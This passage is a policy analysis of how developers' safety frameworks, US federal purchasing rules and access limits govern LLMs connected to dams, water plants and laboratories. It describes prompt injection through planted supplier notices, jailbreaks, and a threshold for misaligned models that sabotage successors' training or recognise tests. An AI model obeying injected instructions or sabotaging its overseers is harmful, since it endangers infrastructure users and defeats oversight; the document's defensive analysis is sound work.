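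At the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it developed for ASL-3. Its recommendation to the industry goes further, calling on developers to make "a strong argument" that their models won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require a strong case that jailbreaks are hard to find and keep using. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation too but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

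The recommendations call for safeguards that withstand stronger attackers as a model's abilities become more dangerous. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, even a well-funded and well-staffed team should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. If a model could automate the work of top research teams, the argument should also cover users backed by the most capable states. The recommendations thus define levels of robustness by the attacker, much like the industrial security standard IEC 62443, but Anthropic commits to only part of these recommendations.

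Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework listed the controls that each AI Safety Level required. Anthropic now uses the levels only to describe protections it already has. It found a list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify the argument a developer must make and the attackers it must cover.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change mainly as a problem of collective action. If one careful developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. A single company may also be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. RAND, an American research institute, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". It also proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the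 quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

Williams and Freund point to another reason, which applies to any rule that burdens a company based on its own findings. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A robustness gate that relied on a vendor's own tests would likewise give the vendor an incentive to test leniently.

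Their first reaction to the new version was "rather negative", chiefly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable on a closer reading because the old commitment already had an escape clause in a footnote, Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the published roadmap of safety goals and the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess its models' overall risk every three to six months. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

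The rules on outside review support that complaint. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. A yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

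### Capabilities, and the one row about placement

Version 3.4 lists four thresholds and requires resistance to jailbreaks for three of them: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, and automated research. These three depend on what a model can do, regardless of where a customer connects it.

The fourth threshold does depend partly on where a model is used. Titled "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", it covers systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets". They must also have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", enough that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to AI used inside major AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors. Later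 it may apply to "AI systems deployed within government and other high-stakes settings".

This row is the closest the policy comes to a rule about integrations, but it is a poor substitute for a robustness requirement. It is mainly about a model that turns against its operators. Its definition includes systems that someone has "directed toward this goal", which could describe a hijacked model, but the evidence it calls for concerns limits on what models can reach, tests of their capabilities, monitoring, and signs that they do not tend to deceive or sabotage. It does not mention tests against injected instructions or false sensor readings. It also concerns far greater harm than a poisoning of one town's water supply or a blackout in one district. For this row, Anthropic plans to describe the risk and its monitoring in its Risk Reports.

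Anthropic puts its rules about particular uses in a separate document that binds customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously, in force since November 12. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes how the company extended its restrictions on code-breaking through the same policy. A usage policy can require a laboratory to supervise a robot, for instance, but that requirement doesn't commit the developer to any level of resistance to attack.

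It is reasonable for developers to tie safeguards to what a model can do. A developer can test what its model knows about pathogens before release, but it cannot inspect thousands of customers' control rooms, and many customers will change how their systems are connected without telling it. Supporters can also argue that these frameworks exist to prevent the largest disasters. But this defence leaves someone else responsible for the site, so a developer's framework cannot be the whole requirement for an integration and at most supplies evidence about one component.

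### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within months of the first version of its own. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic has published five versions in 2026 alone), so the comparison below applies to those editions.

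| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ability to help with chemical or biological weapons or to automate research; for misaligned systems, also reliance and access | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, cyberattack, manipulation or AI research |
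| Robustness standard | A strong argument that jailbreaks are hard to find and keep using | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A safety case that the risk is down to an acceptable level |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
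| What happens on failure | The company explains the gap in a Risk Report; it must delay only in certain competitive situations | No release until the safeguards are sufficient, though the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without them | No general release until the body accepts the safety case |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have stricter written rules than Anthropic for when safeguards fall short, since both make release depend on a finding that the safeguards are adequate. The difference is smaller in practice, because all three companies worry about being the only one to stop. OpenAI can loosen its requirements in response to a rival if it first acknowledges the change publicly, and Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its own adherence might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic promises to delay its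 most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show strong safety measures and it cannot yet match them.

None of the three frameworks sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours that a model must withstand attack. OpenAI lists attackers' success relative to their resources among the evidence it may consider, which is close to what a robustness gate would need. OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat skill at cyberattack as a trigger for safeguards. Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in version 3.0, though cyber had never been a formal category, as Williams and Freund note. The cyber thresholds protect infrastructure against an attacker who uses a model as a tool, but they do not cover a model that the utility has installed itself.

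### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required one for each offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Google DeepMind uses the term, and Anthropic's "strong argument" means much the same thing.

The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, rests on eight numbered claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. Four narrower claims support the second, drawing on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. The section then lists limitations, including that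 models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A safety case for a control room assistant might rest on four claims. Outsiders can get text to the assistant only through outage requests and vendors' notices. A filter removes instructions from both. Expert testers with full documentation spent four weeks trying to get a harmful recommendation past the filter and failed. If one got through anyway, the operator would compare it with the raw readings before acting. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, and might immediately reject the last one if the operator faces 1,000 alarms an hour. A reviewer given only an attack success rate of 2 percent would learn nothing about alarms or vendors' notices. The case can also include protection outside the model, such as an interlock, and combine kinds of evidence that have no common unit.

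Numerical measures are easier to compare and enforce than safety cases. A small water company that receives two 80-page safety cases from rival vendors has no easy way to rank them. A regulator can refuse a product that exceeds a published limit, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one company's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The people who write a safety case also usually want to conclude that the system is safe, and may collect support for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, shortly after contractors had completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. The official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed dangers it should have caught, largely because those involved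 had assumed the aircraft was safe.

The two approaches can be combined. In the control room example, the case includes the testers' four weeks as a number and an explanation of what that number does and doesn't cover. Who accepts the case matters more. In Britain's offshore industry, the company writes it and a public regulator decides whether to accept it. Under the developers' frameworks, people at the same company write the case and decide whether to accept it.

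### What developers have done under pressure

The best evidence that a developer will restrain itself came on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays. News reports differed on what was delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the release was delayed by six weeks.

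Amodei described separate decisions about training, release and internal use. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and no incident had prompted it. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, because Amodei, as quoted by Johnson, said they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

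The release pause got less attention than the six weeks, but it is the better evidence on robustness. Anthropic found that its defences against misuse were too weak and held back products, which is how a robustness gate should work. No law required this, and Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Restraint may therefore cost a developer less than critics assume, although one day's trading is thin evidence. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement what standard the filters had missed or by how much, and Anthropic will decide for itself when they are good enough.

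A government can overrule a developer's judgement about whether a model should stay available. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #173* that the administration's stated reason was a jailbreak of Fable, and that Amodei had told officials he saw no need to shut the model down. Anthropic's policy contained no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is taken offline. A foreign utility that depended on either model would have suddenly lost access to it.

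Anthropic has since let in outside evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes these "embedded evaluators", who belong to independent organisations but work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Johnson, they come from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Under the terms it announced in October, Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. This partly answers the complaint about self-reporting, because an evaluator who sees the tests can say publicly if they were too gentle. But Anthropic still decides whether to release a model, and an evaluator at its offices would not see how a utility had connected the model to its pumps.

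The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, extends some outside scrutiny to Anthropic's rivals. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but whether those rules become stricter will depend on the minimum standards. The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety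 Promises*.

Critics doubt that such voluntary steps are enough. Amodei argues that good practice at one company pushes the others to match it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the standard at the top is still "woefully inadequate" and that Anthropic speeds up the race for more powerful AI by taking part in it. The two disagree less about the need for outside rules. Amodei wants binding law that includes mandatory testing, and Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether those arguments are adequate.

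## Government as buyer: requirements written into purchasing and authorisation

A government that connects AI to its own dams, laboratories and networks can require a level of attack resistance without passing a law, because it can refuse to buy a system that falls short. An agency also knows things a developer usually doesn't, such as which documents the model will read, what equipment it can reach and how busy the operators are. Supporters of this approach add that vendors prefer to build one version of a product, so a condition in a federal contract may also improve what utilities buy.

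Governments can set requirements quickly through purchasing. On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, told agencies to put terms on truthfulness and political neutrality into every new contract for LLMs. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave them three months to update their purchasing policies and told them to write terms that let them end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. By comparison, the EU's robustness duties for critical infrastructure will start more than three years after the AI Act's adoption. OMB could require resistance to hijacking in the same way as neutrality, but so far it hasn't. The memorandum suggests that agencies ask vendors about red-teaming for bias, but not about any other kind of red-teaming.

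Encryption is a precedent for government purchasing requirements influencing the wider market. Since 1995, federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data have had to use products that an accredited laboratory tested against a government standard, FIPS 140. Vendors sell the same products to banks and hospitals, many of which ask for the certificate. But each certificate covers one version, and approval has at times taken more than a year, so agencies have had to choose between a certified version and a newer, uncertified one that fixes its flaws. Agencies would face this choice far more often with language models.

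It is also unclear how much bargaining power agencies have over the largest AI developers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the federal government their chatbots for $1. At that price, a company loses almost no revenue when an agency refuses, but the offer suggests it wants government customers badly enough to accept some conditions.

### What the budget office requires

Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 contain the main rules for civilian agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it.

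The stricter rules in M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on such things as health, safety or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure, movements of robots or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people, and work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an assistant that only advises a dam's operators could qualify.

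Before switching on a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If the agency has no access to the model, it can query the service and observe its answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

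M-25-21 does not set a level of robustness or explicitly require anyone to test the system by attacking it. It lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the sources of risk, such as an input designed to make a model misclassify something, but excludes risks to the security of the data that a model takes in. A maintenance notice with hidden instructions could count as either manipulation or an excluded data security risk. An agency that tested its assistant on 500 ordinary alarms could argue that it had met the testing requirement.

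The Chief AI Officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system if following it would make people less safe or weaken their rights overall, or if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must renew it every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. These conditions are fairly strict, but the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

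Small, short pilots need no waiver if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, even when they move real equipment. The memorandum also doesn't cover AI in national security systems, or basic and applied research unless the research aims to develop AI applications for the agency.

### Authorisation to operate

A second check comes from cybersecurity law. Any information system that an agency runs, or that a contractor runs for it, needs an authorisation to operate before it goes live. The agency first rates how much harm a breach would cause, as low, moderate or high. It then picks security measures, such as those for passwords, logs and backups, from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An assessor checks whether the measures work, and a senior official reads the findings and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

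This official is the closest thing the federal system has to a gatekeeper for integrations, and can refuse a connection for lack of evidence about attacks on the model. However, the catalogue does not require the official to ask for that evidence. NIST's baseline measures for high-rated systems include penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, but a tester can complete it by attacking servers and accounts without giving the model any deceptive documents.

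Agencies buying cloud services rely on FedRAMP, a federal programme in which an independent assessor examines a service once and many agencies reuse the result. Most LLMs reach agencies through the cloud, so FedRAMP seems a natural place to test their robustness. Its traditional penetration tests concentrate on attacks such as deceiving the provider's staff or crossing from one customer's data into another's. When FedRAMP began to fast-track AI chatbots in 2025, the entry conditions concerned features such as single sign-on and the separation of agencies' data. A model running in a secure cloud can therefore still follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's notice.

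NIST is working on a remedy in the form of overlays, which adapt the catalogue to one kind of system by adding or removing measures and filling in blanks, such as how many failed logins lock an account. An overlay for AI agents could specify how many hours of expert attack an agent must withstand. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on October 20, 2026, lists five planned overlays, including ones for LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The page offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI rather than language models, and NIST (2026) asked for comments on its structure and level of detail. According to Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment*, NIST has also asked for information on how to measure the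 security of AI agents, so it seems unlikely to set a number for them soon.

### The executive orders of 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' skill at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Government testers could use the 30 days to look for jailbreaks, but the order doesn't require them to. It also rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory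 licensing.

One clause of the order may increase the number of integrations. It directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These tools could help a small utility a lot. But a model that scans a utility's network will read files and messages that an attacker may have written, and the order sets no condition on how well the model must resist them. Under the same section, CISA is to issue binding directives on cyber defence to civilian agencies. It could use one to require attack tests of models on federal networks, but not of a utility's models.

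A presidential memo later in June told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Protecting a model from theft is a different task from protecting its users when someone hijacks it. The order of September 29 mostly replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. It does not change existing contracts (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*). Further changes may follow, because a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

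### Defence and the national laboratories

Much military AI belongs to national security systems, which the two OMB memoranda exclude. The armed forces have their own authorising officials, who follow a similar process. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 goes further than the civilian rules by requiring the Pentagon to adopt an AI security policy that covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and tampering with models. It also requires security standards for AI contractors, but it sets no required level of resistance to attack.

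Two older military practices come closer to a robustness gate. The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires tests showing that a weapon works as intended against "adaptive adversaries" taking realistic countermeasures. Senior officials must also approve most new kinds of these weapons before they are fielded. Major weapons programmes also undergo an "adversarial assessment", in which a team imitates a specified enemy's hackers while evaluators record whether the unit can still do its job. Because the assessment measures the effect on the mission, it could show whether an operator would notice bad advice from a hijacked AI assistant. These assessments require skilled people, and in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the office that oversees such tests by about half.

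Approval is more scattered in the Department of Energy's laboratories. Contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories, and the department supervises them through contracts and orders. Under its 2022 accelerator safety order, a laboratory checks whether a planned change falls outside the hazards already analysed and the operating limits already approved, and needs the department's approval if it does. Berkeley's agent works inside existing limits, and an operator approves each write, so a laboratory could reasonably conclude that a similar agent needs no new approval. The hazard analysis covers dangers such as radiation and is not designed to show how the agent responds to a poisoned document.

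The order behind the Genesis Mission puts the Energy Secretary in charge of the programme and its platform, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. It calls for cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators, but it does not specify who must approve connecting a particular model to a particular instrument, or what evidence the approver should see. Anthropic's planned connectors between Claude and laboratory instruments would be an obvious case for requiring such approval. M-25-21 does little to fill this gap because, although it presumes that AI is high-impact when it moves dangerous robots or handles hazardous agents, its research exclusion would remove many laboratories' experiments before that presumption applied.

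### Britain's voluntary code

Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, identifies data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as threats. It calls for developers to test systems before release and for operators to test them again before deployment, and it recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI. A department can write these requirements into a contract, but the code leaves the parties to decide how much testing to do and what result counts as a pass.

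British departments also have no exact equivalent of the American authorisation to operate. Under the government's Secure by Design policy, which replaced a system of formal accreditation, a senior official remains accountable for a service's security throughout its life. Independent reviewers examine departments' most important systems under a separate scheme called GovAssure. Continuous responsibility suits models that keep changing, but there is no single point at which someone must decide whether to refuse a connection. Staff at the AI Security Institute, a government body, regularly attack frontier models' safeguards. A department that wanted evidence of how a model withstands attack could ask the institute for advice, but no rule requires the institute to test each connection.

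### One purchase from tender to connection

Suppose the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the Hoover Dam, buys an LLM assistant for a hydropower control room. The assistant reads alarms, maintenance records and suppliers' notices, and recommends which generating units to stop. Under the current rules, this hypothetical purchase would pass through the following stages.

| Stage | What the agency must or should do | Attack evidence it could demand | Do the rules demand it? |
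|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | List risks; decide whether the use is likely to be high-impact | A description of the attacker that the assistant must resist | No |
| Market research | Seek realistic demonstrations where practicable | A demonstration in which testers plant false notices | No |
| Tender | State whether the use is high-impact; request the model's documentation | Earlier red-team reports, as a condition of bidding | No, though the documentation may include some |
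| Selection | Test the offers as far as practicable | A comparison of the offers under the same attacks | No, only their capabilities and limitations |
| Contract | Secure the right to regular evaluation | A minimum level of resistance, and a new test after each model change | No |
| Tests before use | Test; assess the impact; obtain an internal review and a signature | A report on attempts to hijack the assistant | No, the type of test is open |
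| Authorisation to operate | Check security measures; accept the remaining risk | Attacks on the model as well as the network | Only penetration testing, if the system is rated high |
| After connection | Monitor performance and security | Repeated attacks, and drills for operators | Monitoring only |

The bureau has to test the assistant several times, but no stage requires anyone to try to turn the model against the operators. An official who notices this could add such a test at any stage, but the tender and the contract are the best places to require it, because after the award the vendor can refuse extra work or charge for it.

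Parts of M-25-22 would suit such a demand well. Vendors must give the agency enough access and time for an independent evaluation, or run the tests themselves under close supervision. The agency must use its own test data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see. Secrecy matters even more for attacks than for ordinary questions, since a vendor that knew the 200 planted notices in advance could block those and leave the assistant open to the next one. The contract would also have to permit testers to attack the assistant, because developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards.

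Updates are harder to deal with because the vendor might replace the underlying model a month after the bureau's tests. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. It tells them to consider asking for notice of new features. M-25-21 calls for reassessment after a significant modification, but the bureau can't reassess a change it doesn't know about. For a control room, the contract should probably fix the model version and let the bureau decide when to move to a new one.

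### Objections and replies

The easiest way around the rules is to classify a use as something other than high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office said AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. Yet M-25-21's own list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening and hiring. An agency could similarly reason that its AI assistant merely supports a dam's operator. For a listed use, the agency must put each such decision in writing and publish a summary, and OMB can ask to see the decision. These requirements can expose a careless decision afterwards, but they don't stop the agency from connecting the AI to the dam's systems.

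Another gap is that both memoranda exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. Specialised control room software would probably not be excluded, but an office program that summarises suppliers' notices for control room operators might be, even though an attacker could use it to mislead them. *OMB Issues Memo to Increase Commercial Procurement Across Federal Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that OMB urged agencies in April to buy more ordinary commercial products, which may widen this gap.

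Critics also doubt that agencies have the staff to judge evidence from attack testing. A contracting officer may not be able to tell whether a red-team campaign was rigorous, and CISA, which would be a natural source of help, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists finds that AI guidance layered on top of purchasing rules is hard for agencies and vendors to follow, especially on when to carry out assessments.

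Agencies don't all need their own experts, though, because one central team could do the testing and share the result, as with certificates for a standard configuration. M-25-21 already directs agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) treats purchasing data as a government-wide asset and has agencies report technology contracts to OMB. Those reports could show a central team which models are most widely used. The June order also expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Sharing would cut the work considerably, but each site would still need someone who understands what its own assistant reads and controls.

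The executive branch can withdraw purchasing rules without a new law, just as it can issue them. The purchasing memorandum that M-25-22 replaced had lasted about six months, and the memorandum on neutrality expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. A vendor is unlikely to spend two years making a model more robust for a requirement that the next budget director may cancel. Congress could fix this by writing the requirement into law, but that would be slower, and purchasing was attractive because it was fast.

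Federal purchasing rules are limited most by who owns the infrastructure. They cover federal dams, bases, laboratories and offices, but private companies supply most American homes with electricity, and local governments own the water systems that serve most people. Vendors may offer utilities the version they built for federal buyers, as supporters argue, but evidence from a federal control room would not show how the same model behaves when a town connects it to different pumps and gives it different permissions.

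Congress could reach some of these utilities directly by attaching a robustness condition to federal loans and grants that pay for AI. The condition would work like an existing rule for water systems, which since 2014 have generally had to use American iron and steel in projects financed by the main federally backed loan funds. A utility that paid for a model with its own money could still connect it without meeting the condition.

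## Limiting what the model can touch instead of certifying the model

Certificates, developers' frameworks and purchasing rules all depend on somebody judging how well a model resists attack. Supporters of access limits would rather not rely on that judgement. They assume that an attacker will eventually take control of the model, and ask what the attacker could then do with it. On this view, an operator may connect a model that does badly in red-team tests if an attacker could do nothing serious with it, but no test score would justify connecting a model that an attacker could use to poison a town's water.

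This approach applies the gate to the design of the connection. An inspector would check which data the model can read, which commands it can send, and what blocks dangerous commands. An engineer can verify most of this from account settings, wiring and a few trials, whereas there is no agreed way to verify a model's worst-case resistance. The findings also remain valid after most updates. For example, a valve with a mechanical stop at 40 percent can't open any further even if the vendor replaces the model.

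### Why supporters assume the model will fail

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C and published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes one of the clearest arguments for this assumption. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a command on the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its operator's instructions and a supplier's notice as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

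Developers can mark outside text as data, filter out suspicious phrases, or train a model to give priority to its operator. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, expects such methods to make attacks harder but doubts they will ever stop attacks completely. The NCSC article therefore advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model, and adds that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

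This argument depends on how current language models work, and it might not apply to a different kind of model. It also covers only hijacking through text, so it has little bearing on jailbreaks or falsified sensor readings. But supporters of access limits need to show only that nobody can rule out a model failing at a particular plant, which is a weaker claim than that every model will fail.

They also have a reason to act early. According to David C, attacks on website databases peaked around 2010, when many sites had already been built without defences. Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, see the same pattern in utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They urge federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to build in resilience now,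 before changing course becomes too expensive. They add that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when something goes wrong.

### Six ways to limit a connection

The most detailed official advice on limiting what a model can touch at industrial sites is the voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, published in December 2025. Six measures, most of them in that guidance, form the core of this approach. A water plant whose AI assistant reads sensor data, maintenance records and suppliers' notices can illustrate them.

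**Least privilege** means giving the model only the access that its task requires. An assistant that summarises maintenance records, for example, gets permission to read them but no account on the control network. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can still misuse the access it has, but that won't include permissions that someone granted for convenience and forgot about. Staff must approve new access for each new task, and the assistant can't answer questions about equipment whose data it can't access.

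David C recommends a stricter version, which came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While the plant's assistant reads a supplier's notice, it has no more power over the pumps than the supplier has. This prevents an instruction hidden in the notice from stopping a pump, but it also prevents the assistant from rescheduling the pump itself when the notice reports a late delivery.

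With **one-way data flow**, the plant sends data out to the model, and the model has no route back in. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer this arrangement to giving an AI system standing access to the control network. The strongest form uses a data diode, hardware that physically carries signals in only one direction, so a hijacked model can't send commands back through it. The model also can't adjust anything or request a reading that the plant did not export.

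Many useful tasks don't need a return path. The agencies give a fictional example in which AI is used to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with the goal of cutting downtime by 25 percent. This requires only outgoing data. But the exported data can help someone plan a more precise attack if it leaks, and an employee can still carry bad advice from the AI back into the control room.

**Interlocks** matter most once a model can send commands. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to the safety systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. The same kind of system can stop a hijacked model.

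The limits need to be chosen carefully, because small permitted changes can add up. Suppose the water plant normally adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and an interlock lets the assistant change the dose by at most 0.2 milligrams per litre at a time. If the assistant can make a change every five minutes, twelve increases would add 2.4 milligrams per litre in an hour and more than double the dose. The interlock therefore also needs to enforce a maximum dose, and a minimum dose because water with too little chlorine can carry disease. It should use a different sensor from the model's, because one false reading could otherwise affect both.

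An interlock makes the plant somewhat less flexible, since engineers must set the limits for ordinary days and an unusual day may require a dose outside them. It also misses commands that are dangerous only in context, such as opening a breaker while the neighbouring line is out of service. And an attacker may want the interlock to trip. Stopping a chemical reactor usually makes it safe, but stopping a water pump or a power station may be the harm the attacker intended.

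Laboratories are starting to get a common way to describe such limits. The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic has opened to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, gives each instrument a driver, software that translates an AI agent's commands for the device. The driver also produces a file that lists what the agent can measure and adjust and which safety limits will apply. Users supply much of this information, either directly or in a conversation with an AI agent, so an engineer should check the resulting limits independently. Otherwise a mistake in that conversation could weaken the limits meant to contain the agent.

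**Operator confirmation** holds a command until a person approves it. It can stop a wrong command that lies within the interlock's limits if the person has the time and information to recognise the error. But it delays every command it holds, and the person may still approve a harmful one that looks sensible. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

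**Manual fallback** lets staff switch the model off and run the plant by hand or with conventional automation. This limits how long an attack can last, but it doesn't prevent harm done before somebody notices. The agencies recommend deciding in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant switches back. They also suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and whether operators can turn its AI features off.

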